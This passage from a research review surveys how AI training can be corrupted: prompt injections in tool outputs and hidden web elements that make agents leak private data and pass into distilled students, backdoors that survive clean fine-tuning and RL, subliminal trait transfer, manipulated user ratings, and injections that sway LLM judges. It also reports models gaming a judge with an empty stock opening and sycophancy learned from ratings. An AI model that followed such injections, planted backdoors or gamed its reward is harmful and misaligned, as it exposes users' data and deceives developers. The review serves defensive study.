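The attacker in this experiment controls only a tool or some web pages that the teacher will use. On τ-Bench, the researchers put the injection in the output of a tool that looked like part of the shop's compliance system. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they put it in page elements that a human visitor wouldn't see but the agent would read. Both injections told the agent to send private information to an outside address. The experiments ran in simulation, with no real users.

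The teacher's work yielded about 4,000 training samples on τ-Bench, 200 of them contaminated, and about 54,000 on WebArena, 1,242 of them contaminated. The paper reports how many contaminated samples reached the training set but not how many the judges rejected, so it is hard to say how well the judges stopped them.

After fine-tuning the students, the researchers gave them new tasks with the same injected text in view.

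| | τ-Bench (Qwen-2.5-7B) | WebArena (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Obeyed the injection before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Obeyed the injection after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Completed the task before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Completed the task after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The paper describes the 17% and 41% figures only as the student's vulnerability to the injection the teacher saw. They appear to measure the student before fine-tuning.

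The contaminated students were also much better at their tasks. On τ-Bench, the contaminated student completed slightly more tasks than one trained on clean trajectories, which completed 41.7%. A developer who judged the contaminated model by its task success would have had good reason to release it.

### Did the contaminated samples cause the rise?

The table compares an untrained student with a student trained on contaminated data. A comparison with a student trained on clean data and then shown the same injection would settle the question. Boisvert and colleagues trained such students but report no attack success rate for them with this injection.

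This gap matters because obeying the injection takes some skill. The agent has to issue a correctly formatted command, since the test environment rejects malformed ones. Before fine-tuning, the WebArena student completed 0.6% of its tasks, so it could barely operate a browser. Clean training would have taught it to issue valid commands, which might also have made it obey the injection more often. Some of the rise from 41% to 91.65% could therefore come from improved competence. Clean training could instead have taught the student to stick to its task, in which case the damage is greater than the table shows.

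In the same paper's direct-poisoning experiment, the researchers edited trajectories themselves to pair a harmless-looking piece of text with the data leak. The text contained no instruction, so a competent model would have no reason to leak anything on reading it. Students trained on enough of these samples leaked data almost every time they read the text, while students trained on too few never did. This shows that bad trajectories can put a new behaviour into an agent's weights, but it remains uncertain how much of the environment-poisoning result comes from that effect.

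A second limitation is that the injected text also served as the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues define environment poisoning with the trigger and the injected instruction as separate pieces of text, but in the test the student saw the instruction again. The experiment shows that the student became far more likely to obey one particular injection, but not whether it would leak data without being told to or obey an injection in different words. An attacker would have to show the student the same text after release, which is easiest if the student uses the same page or tool that the teacher did.

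The teacher models are also old. Llama-3.1-70B came out in 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically to resist injected instructions. Models followed only 3.9% of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested, although a targeted attack would probably succeed more often.

If a modern teacher obeyed injections 4% of the time, an attacker who wanted 100 obedient trajectories would need about 2,500 encounters. In the other 2,400, the teacher would read the injection and carry on with its work, so a student trained on all 2,500 would mostly see examples of resistance. Developers already use such examples deliberately. *CoDeL* (2026), a method for training agents to withstand injection, generally has the model imitate trajectories in which the attack failed, and replaces the bad step in those where it succeeded. A more resistant teacher would therefore produce fewer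 bad examples and more good ones, but the paper has no experiment that varies the teacher's resistance.

### How few samples are enough

The direct-poisoning experiment also measured how many bad samples a backdoor needs.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
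| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, 20 extra samples took the backdoor from hardly ever working to almost always working. Because the jump is so steep, the threshold could easily be different in another training run. But the order of magnitude agrees with what Souly, Rando and colleagues found for pretraining, where 250 documents were enough.

Larger student models were no safer. With 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% of the time against models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The backdoor could also carry over to a different task. The researchers trained student models on the shop's trajectories and tested them at a simulated airline's service desk, where the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of cases and the 3-billion-parameter model in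 1%.

How well the attack stayed hidden depended on the type of malicious action. Boisvert and colleagues tried a variant on WebArena in which the triggered agent went to the attacker's website instead of leaking data. The attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A developer would be more likely to notice that drop, and a filter that keeps successful trajectories would be more likely to remove the examples that teach the redirect.

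### Screening the trajectories

The researchers ran four guardrail models, which developers use to flag harmful text, on the data from the environment-poisoning experiment. The table shows the share of contaminated samples each model caught and, in brackets, the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | WebArena | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
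| AprielGuard | 69.3% (0.0%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% (6.0%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

These results are poor, given that each contaminated sample contained the full text of an injection. AprielGuard did well on the web data but caught fewer than one in ten contaminated samples on τ-Bench. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench samples because of the addresses and card details that fill customer-service conversations.

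However, the scoring is stricter than a developer would need. Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the turn that contained the injection. A developer who throws out the whole trajectory doesn't need to know which turn was flagged, so in practice GPT-OSS-Safeguard would remove more than 20.8% of the contaminated samples, though it would also remove half of the good ones.

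The researchers argue that enough contaminated samples would survive screening to create a backdoor. On τ-Bench, a 20.8% detection rate leaves 158 of 200, well above the 100 that gave 97% success in the direct-poisoning experiment. On WebArena, AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate leaves about 381 of 1,242 (the paper says 372). That is between the 225 at which the attack first worked at all and the 454 used for the next reported result, 99.1%. The argument is plausible, but the researchers didn't retrain a student on the remaining samples.

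Guardrails were hardly more effective once the student was running. LlamaFirewall, another guardrail, reduced the attack success rate on WebArena from 91.65% to 84.55%, while Granite Guardian made no clear difference. On τ-Bench, the attack still succeeded every time with either guardrail. Detecting the attack is difficult for a guardrail that checks one step at a time, because some agents routinely send customer data to outside services, and whether doing so is an attack depends on what the user asked for.

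### Further training on clean data

Further training on clean examples did not remove the backdoor in tests by Boisvert and colleagues. They had poisoned their models heavily and directly, with bad samples making up 50% of the data on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean samples, the τ-Bench model still leaked data more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. The WebArena model leaked data every time, even after training on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned.

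They also tried a detector called Watch the Weights. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they moved, and flags any input that activates those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to their clean calibration data, which didn't resemble the tasks closely enough.

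Agents often go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers ran GRPO on a backdoored τ-Bench model, using 200 clean tasks and a reward for completing them. Over three passes through the data, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

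This result is unsurprising because the trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the model never leaked data during training and there was no leak for the reward to penalise. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and then completed the task would have received the full reward. The starting model's scores match those of the directly poisoned student (35.4% task success), not the environment-poisoned one (43.8%), so the finding strictly applies only to backdoors that the attacker put into the data by hand.

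Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found similar persistence in a backdoor introduced much earlier, during pretraining. They planted text in 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then trained the model to be a command-line agent using only clean data. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command in 92.0% of test cases after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after GRPO. These rates are higher than single-attempt rates would be, because a case counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The trigger in those tests was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. When the trigger was a rare string in other material that the agent read, the final success rate was only 10.5%.

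### When reinforcement learning makes a backdoor stronger

In these experiments, reinforcement learning left the backdoor about as strong as before. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it made a nearly dormant backdoor much stronger. The researchers added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which taught the models to forward questions to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the models did this for at most 0.2% of questions, few enough for a routine check to miss. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) with clean questions and an ordinary reward for correct answers.

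Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so for nearly every training question. The server returned correct answers, so the rare attempts in which a model contacted it scored better than the model's other attempts at the same question, and GRPO made contact more likely. Across the experiments, the contact rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of question used in training and to between 13% and 30% on other kinds.

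Together with Boisvert and colleagues' result, this suggests that the effect of clean reinforcement learning depends on how the planted behaviour relates to the reward. Training strengthens a behaviour that earns extra reward if it occurs at least occasionally, and leaves a behaviour that never occurs during training unchanged. Lai and colleagues expect that training would suppress a behaviour that reduces the model's reward.

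The attack needs a lot to go right:

- The attacker has already poisoned an earlier stage of training.
- The training environment lets the model contact outside servers, and the attacker's server stays reachable throughout.
- The server gives better answers than the model can. In the experiments it held the correct answer to every training and test question.
- The developer trains on public datasets, which the attacker can look up in advance, and the questions overlap with those in the fine-tuning data.

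The planted behaviour must also be strong enough initially. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a model trained on fewer poisoned examples, reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour. For these reasons, they consider the attack hard to carry out in practice.

In one part of the study, the injection arrived during training itself. The server's answers included an instruction to copy a recommendation for a certain brand of 3D printer. Training gave Qwen3-8B credit only for its own text, not for predicting the server's, but the model copied the recommendation into its answers, and those answers earned rewards. On 103 separate questions about which printer to buy, the share of answers naming the brand rose from 7% to 68%. The model named it even when it didn't contact the server, so the preference was now in its weights.

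The same attempt failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the instruction as an attempt to make it advertise something and refused to copy it. This result comes from a single model and a fairly blatant instruction, but it supports the suspicion that results from older or weaker models overstate how easily newer ones would pick up an injection. Claude Haiku 4.5 still learned to forward questions to the server, which involved no suspicious text for it to refuse.

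### Does contamination pass on through synthetic data?

A contaminated model may be used to produce training data for other models. Developers often have a model answer large numbers of ordinary questions and train the next model on the answers, known as synthetic data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether planted content spreads this way. They poisoned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with content such as uniformly positive opinions of a politician or a false value for a mathematical constant, then had it answer questions from standard training sets.

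Very little of the planted content appeared in the model's answers. The paper's text reports a rate below 0.1% of answers, but its tables show somewhat higher rates for a few attacks, up to 1.10%. Even that is lower than the 2% of the model's training data that was poisoned.

The explanation is that hardly anybody asks about the poisoned subject. The number of planted answers in a synthetic dataset is roughly

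$$N_{\text{planted}} = N \times q \times a$$

where N is the number of questions, q is the share that touch the poisoned topic, and a is the chance that the teacher gives the planted answer to such a question. Liang and colleagues measured q in three public collections, one of them for two different topics. The last column below assumes the worst case, in which a is 1.

| Collection | Questions | Share on the poisoned topic | Planted answers at most |
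|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, general instructions (first topic) | 939,343 | 0.09% | about 845 |
| HH-RLHF, alignment | 160,800 | 0.23% | about 370 |
| Tulu-3, general instructions (second topic) | 939,343 | 0.24% | about 2,254 |
| OpenO1, reasoning | 3,201,061 | 0.00% (rounded) | fewer than 160 |

Poisoning the teacher more heavily can raise *a* but not *q*, which depends on the questions the developer chooses. The researchers therefore conclude that ordinary synthetic-data training is strongly resistant to existing attacks.

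Planted answers make up a small share of the data, but a large dataset could still contain many of them. Sampling 5,000 questions from Tulu-3 would produce only about 12 planted answers, even for the more common topic, while using the whole collection could produce over 2,000. Other experiments have created backdoors with 100 to 250 examples, although the comparison is loose because those backdoors relied on a distinctive trigger and one fixed response. Still, the protection from a low share probably weakens as synthetic datasets grow, and Liang and colleagues worked with only a few thousand training samples. They also built a method that spreads planted content much further.

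The same obstacle is even stronger for backdoors with rare triggers. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), six teachers with known backdoors each trained a student on a clean, widely used set of instructions. When the trigger appeared, every student gave harmful answers less than 6% of the time, because the triggers hardly occurred in those instructions. The researchers also showed that an attacker who anticipates the developer's data can build a backdoor that does pass to the student.

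Whether a student model picks up a teacher's backdoor also depends on how much information it gets from the teacher. Students usually train on text the teacher wrote, but they can instead learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries much more information. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods using teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of such requests. Students that matched the teachers' probabilities on everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, depending on the model, although they had seen no examples of the backdoor being triggered.

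A teacher model's backdoor can pass to a student when the trigger does occur in the training questions. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of the questions. The backdoor then worked on 56.7% of triggered requests in a student trained on the teacher's text, and on 89.2% with on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. With the trigger in 0.5% of the questions, on-policy distillation still produced attack success rates of 31.7% to 71.7% across four pairs of models. Removing the student's harmful answers before training on the rest did not stop the transfer.

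These results are consistent with each other if the main protection is that the attacker cannot influence what the teacher is asked. Liang and colleagues state this as an assumption. It holds fairly well when a developer feeds a fixed list of questions to a chat model, but not when the teacher is an agent that browses the web, because each page the agent opens becomes part of its input, and the attacker may have written that page. That is why environment poisoning could put an injection into 5% of a dataset, while less than 0.25% of ordinary questions touched on a poisoned topic.

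### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The argument about rare questions assumes that planted content spreads only through answers that contain it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an exception. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal. No filter based on the data's meaning could find this preference, because the data contains nothing about cats.

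Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and student start from the same model. The explanation is still debated, but the prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student with nearly the same weights seems to reproduce those numbers most easily by adopting the preference behind them.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of additional weights instead of the original ones. It was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same system message in testing as in training. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching message and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An attacker could hardly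 rely on a developer choosing settings that produce the effect.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a political figure, had them answer ordinary instructions briefly, and removed every answer with a visible trace of the preference. Student models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they came from a different model family. The strength of the effect varied widely. When the preference was for one of the political figures, 96% of Qwen3-14B's answers about its favourites named him, compared with 6% for Gemma-4-12B.

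None of the 11 data-level defences the researchers tried reliably stopped the transfer, including a judge given full details of how the attack worked. Having another model paraphrase every answer also failed, whereas the rewriting of web pages described earlier destroyed most backdoor triggers. But every sample in the main experiments came from the poisoned teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the strength of the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned samples, not their number, so a few contaminated answers in a large dataset would probably do little.

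*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which clean data had the opposite effect. A teacher model instructed to reply only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A student model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it didn't.

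The researchers' explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the student can't learn which one goes with the teacher's odd behaviour. Adding examples of the same task without the name or the behaviour lets it link the behaviour to the name. The researchers got similar results with a dataset of old-fashioned bird names that no teacher had written, so the effect isn't limited to number lists or to a shared starting model. A developer who checks data in batches could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that batch with clean data.

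In the subliminal experiments, the researchers put the hidden instruction in the teacher's prompt, and it applied to every poisoned example. An injection in a web page or tool result could in principle have the same effect, and the trajectories it affected might show no sign of it. But it would normally stay in the teacher's context for only one task. To influence thousands of examples, it would have to reach the teacher thousands of times or get into something the teacher reads at the start of every task, such as a shared memory or saved instructions.

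## Can users' ratings or an AI judge's scores be manipulated to corrupt training?

A rating only marks one of the model's answers as better or worse, whereas a planted training example gives the model text to imitate. An attacker who controls ratings therefore needs the model to produce the answer they want to reinforce at least some of the time, and prompt injection is one way to make it do so.

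### From a rating to a change in the weights

In the usual arrangement, a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe two standard ways of training on such pairs. In one, the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score. Its scores should predict which response people picked:

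$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for this step. A false label affects the chat model indirectly, by shifting the reward model that scores many of its answers.

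Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how strongly the model in training is tied to the starting model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall because the preferred response became more likely or because the rejected one became less likely. This limits some attacks.

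Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train on ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up, without needing pairs to compare. It raises the probability of responses that users liked and lowers that of responses they disliked. Developers can also use ratings more indirectly through rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses and is fine-tuned on the one with the best score.

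Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. The judge reads the prompt, the responses and a rubric (written criteria for a good answer), and its verdict enters the training data as a person's would.

### Which ratings reach training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on ordinary users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Rating a response shares the whole conversation with OpenAI, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that training is the default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI does not train by default on data from business and education plans or from the API, which developers use to build their own applications.

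These policies permit training on user data but don't explain how a thumbs-up becomes a training signal. OpenAI revealed more in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, though nobody had attacked it. The company said afterwards that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes similar problems with models trained to predict users' thumbs ratings. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. After an experiment with these predictions failed, the developers stopped using them as a direct reward and kept them as one score among several in rejection sampling. An attacker's upvotes would have less influence there than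 in a system that trained on them directly.

Sincere ratings can also reward the wrong thing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations that risked undermining their judgement. A company looking for manipulated ratings would have to find them in data that is already skewed.

### Tay and the first poisoning experiments

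In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was meant to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day users had gotten it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Many of the worst posts repeated text that users had asked it to repeat, so the incident is weak evidence that users changed the model's weights. It does show how quickly strangers will abuse a system that learns in public.

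Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, simulated an attack on a developer who accepts training examples from outside contributors. They planted between 20 and 400 examples in a set of roughly 5,000 to teach models to treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters then misclassified negative texts containing the name almost every time, on 13 tasks that were absent from the training data. As few as 100 examples could be enough, and larger models were easier to poison. But the attacker in this study writes both the input and the desired output, which a user who can only rate responses cannot do.

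Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, planted whole preference pairs to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable light. They added 3,500 pairs to one public dataset (1% of its size) and 2,000 to another (4.6%). Reward models trained on the result chose the planted kind of response over the one people had preferred in 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 14% to 67% for clean reward models. In most of the experiments, a single round of training against the poisoned reward model at least doubled how often the chat model produced such responses.

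### What an ordinary user can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can only type prompts and rate responses, like any other user. The model writes every response. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes the true one, then rates the false answer up and the true one down. If the company trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, and the change may carry over to people who ask the question normally.

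This is only loosely a prompt injection, because the user may ask for a false sentence and the model does nothing wrong by writing one. The harm comes later, when the company treats a rating from a contrived conversation as evidence of what a good answer looks like.

Hillel and colleagues first tested the best case for an attacker, one with privileged access to the dataset, by writing the poisoned training examples themselves. After preference training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Results for an ordinary user were lower and varied much more. Each set in the table also has 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and the training method is KTO except in the last row.

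| What the attacker promoted | False option chosen, of two | False answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, from 5% | no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7%, from 34% | no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal, with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The two figures for the invented animal came from two ways of phrasing the attacker's requests. The higher figure came from requests that included the question the attacker wanted to influence.

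Each multiple-choice question has two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% means that the model lost its preference for the true answer. That is serious, but it does not show that the model was convinced the animal exists. The rise to 65% is better evidence that it had learned the claim.

On open questions, which are closer to normal use, the false claims had no effect in sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely, whereas the claim about the invented animal contradicted what the model would otherwise have said.

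The paper describes the DPO result as comparable to KTO's, which overstates their similarity given a fall from at least 51% to 11%. A developer's choice of training method could therefore matter a good deal.

The study trained only models with about 7 billion parameters, in a simulated feedback pipeline where public preference data stood in for other users. GPT-5 produced the false statements on request 43% of the time, close to the even split that the attack needs, but the researchers could not retrain it to see whether it would learn from the ratings.

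One in ten is also a very high share for one attacker in a service with many users. But when the researchers varied the amounts, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for pretraining documents. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. All 100 reached the training set, however. If a company trained on a random 1% of its ratings, the attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 100 used, and a limit on feedback per account would probably prevent that.

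### A learned preference may never show

A model can learn a planted preference and still not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the pairs in a DPO training set favoured an attacker's response. Before training, two models gave that response a higher probability than its alternative in 6.5% and 1.3% of cases. After training, they did so in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases, but the attack success rate was only 30% for one model and 7% for the other.

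The suggested explanation follows from the DPO formula. Training made the attacker's response more probable than one particular alternative, but a model writing freely can produce many others. This may also partly explain why DPO weakened the attack by Hillel and colleagues.

Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data overcomes the difficulty. They tested poisoning each alone and both together, trying to teach models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

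Poisoning the fine-tuning data worked well until the developer applied clean preference training, which brought the attack success rate close to zero. Poisoning the reward model's labels was also harmless alone, even when the researchers swapped 5% of them. When both were poisoned, PPO restored the backdoor. The DPO attack worked alone at a 2% poisoning rate. When the fine-tuning data was poisoned too, the attack success rate reached almost 100% with no more than 1% of the preference pairs poisoned. About 22 poisoned examples out of 4,500 refusals were enough in the fine-tuning stage.

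This is probably because a reward strengthens only what a model already does, which also explains Lai and colleagues' result. Without poisoned fine-tuning examples, the model hardly ever complied with the harmful requests. The same reasoning helps explain the strong results in *Best-of-Venom*, where the planted responses were in both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's training data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the two models weakened the attack.

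A company that tested these datasets separately could therefore conclude that neither was dangerous. An injection that changes some stored responses and skews their ratings would contaminate both datasets at once, but no experiment here tests that combination.

### How many labels have to be wrong?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how reward models deteriorate as more of their labels become false. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs in a public human preference dataset, then trained two kinds of reward model on the result. Wu tracked the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses.

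Halving the margin required swapping 16.3% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. The dataset, HH-RLHF, contains about 160,000 comparisons, so these shares of the full set would be roughly 26,000 and 52,000 labels. A single user is unlikely to be able to swap that many.

More worryingly, the usual test, which measures how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, showed little of the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, well above the share that halved the margin, it still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly.

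Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu could detect the corruption by training several reward models or comparing one with a clean reference, but developers rarely have either.

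Asking raters to check their labels might not reveal tampering. In a related experiment, Wu had 50 people compare AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the screen showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Raters would probably also overlook labels that someone else had altered after they entered them.

These thresholds apply to random errors, which largely cancel each other out. An attacker's labels all push in the same direction, and Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack succeeded with 3,500 planted pairs. The effect also depends on which pairs are changed. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Theory hasn't settled how many pairs an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization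 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a large number of them, and later attacks that flip a small, carefully selected set of existing labels.

### Text that instructs its judge

An LLM judge has to read what it scores, so an instruction in that text can influence the score. David C described the same problem with the recruiter's CVs. In the travel company's support system, a judge that compares two draft replies also reads the customer's ticket. A sentence in the ticket about approved refunds could lead the judge to prefer the draft that grants one, even if the assistant didn't obey that sentence when writing either draft.

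*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI judges and security. The measured success rates of attacks vary widely. The first two rows of the table come from *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025), and the rest come from the survey. "Optimised" means that software searched for wording that would sway the judge.

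| Injected text | Judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | Two models with 3 billion parameters | about 5% |
| Optimised | The same two models | 31% to 32% |
| Best handwritten instruction | Four open models | about 40% |
| Optimised | The same four models | 89% to 99% |
| Several methods | Three open models | 50% to 68% |
| The same methods | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 27% to 44% |

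In the experiment by Maloyan and colleagues, random text of similar length changed 1.2% to 1.5% of verdicts, so the 5% for handwritten instructions is a small but real effect. They also ran the optimised method behind the 89% to 99% result on their own two judges, and it succeeded only 23% to 24% of the time. A success rate from one set of judges and questions is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another. Even the wording of the judge's own instructions made a difference of up to 40 percentage points in one study that the survey covers.

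Most of these judges are now old, and newer models may do better, but resisting injected commands may not be enough. Wu asked 15 models to compare two responses, then pressed them to change their answers. Among the 13 models with clean results, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. This was not an injection, because Wu applied the pressure as the user, whom a model is supposed to heed, but it suggests that a judge's preferences are easy to change.

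Using several judges makes manipulation harder. In one surveyed study, committees of seven different models reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 19%, because text that sways one model often fails on another. Judges were more easily swayed when scoring a single response than when comparing two, and more easily on translation than on mathematics.

### From a false score to a trained model

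The effect of a false score depends on how the developer uses it. If the judge filters a dataset, as in the trajectory pipelines described earlier, one mistake lets in one bad example. But when the judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model is trained repeatedly towards whatever scores well, so behaviour that the judge occasionally rewards by mistake can become habitual.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* where an AI judge's scores corrupted training without any attacker. They were training a model to answer reasoning questions, with a large Qwen model judging whether each answer matched a reference. Training collapsed when the model learned that the judge would accept a stock opening phrase with no solution, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

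Zhao and colleagues gave ten nearly empty answers to a range of judges. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, the Qwen judge 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 only 0.7%. To build more resistant judges, the researchers added 20,000 examples of empty openings, labelled as wrong, to an existing training set of 160,000. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, and their verdicts on ordinary answers still agreed closely with people's.

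A second study examined how deliberately manipulated verdicts affect a model trained on them. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited the judge's rubric and left the responses unchanged. The edits looked reasonable, and the judge did as well as before on the benchmark a developer would use to approve them. On other data, its agreement with human raters fell from 61.9% to 52.4% for helpfulness and from 82.6% to 54.7% for harmlessness.

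The researchers then used DPO to train models on the judge's verdicts. Models trained with the edited rubric won about 40% of comparisons against models trained with the original, and only 23.9% in the worst case. In one example, an edited rubric favoured brevity, and the resulting model gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better.

Taking a majority vote of three judges helped much less here. It recovered at most 3.7 percentage points of the lost accuracy, presumably because all three judges used the same rubric. Using several judges protects against a weakness in one of them but does little against a fault in their shared instructions.

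Al Masoud and colleagues tabulate eight attacks on judges, and only these two involve a model trained on the corrupted scores. In one, the model found the weakness itself, and in the other, an editor changed the rubric. None of the eight covers the full route from an injection in the text being judged, through the judge's score, to tests of a model trained on that score. Each step has some support separately, so the full route is plausible, but its success rate is unknown. Multiplying the published rates would give a misleading estimate because they come from different judges and tasks.

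### Rewards that a program can check

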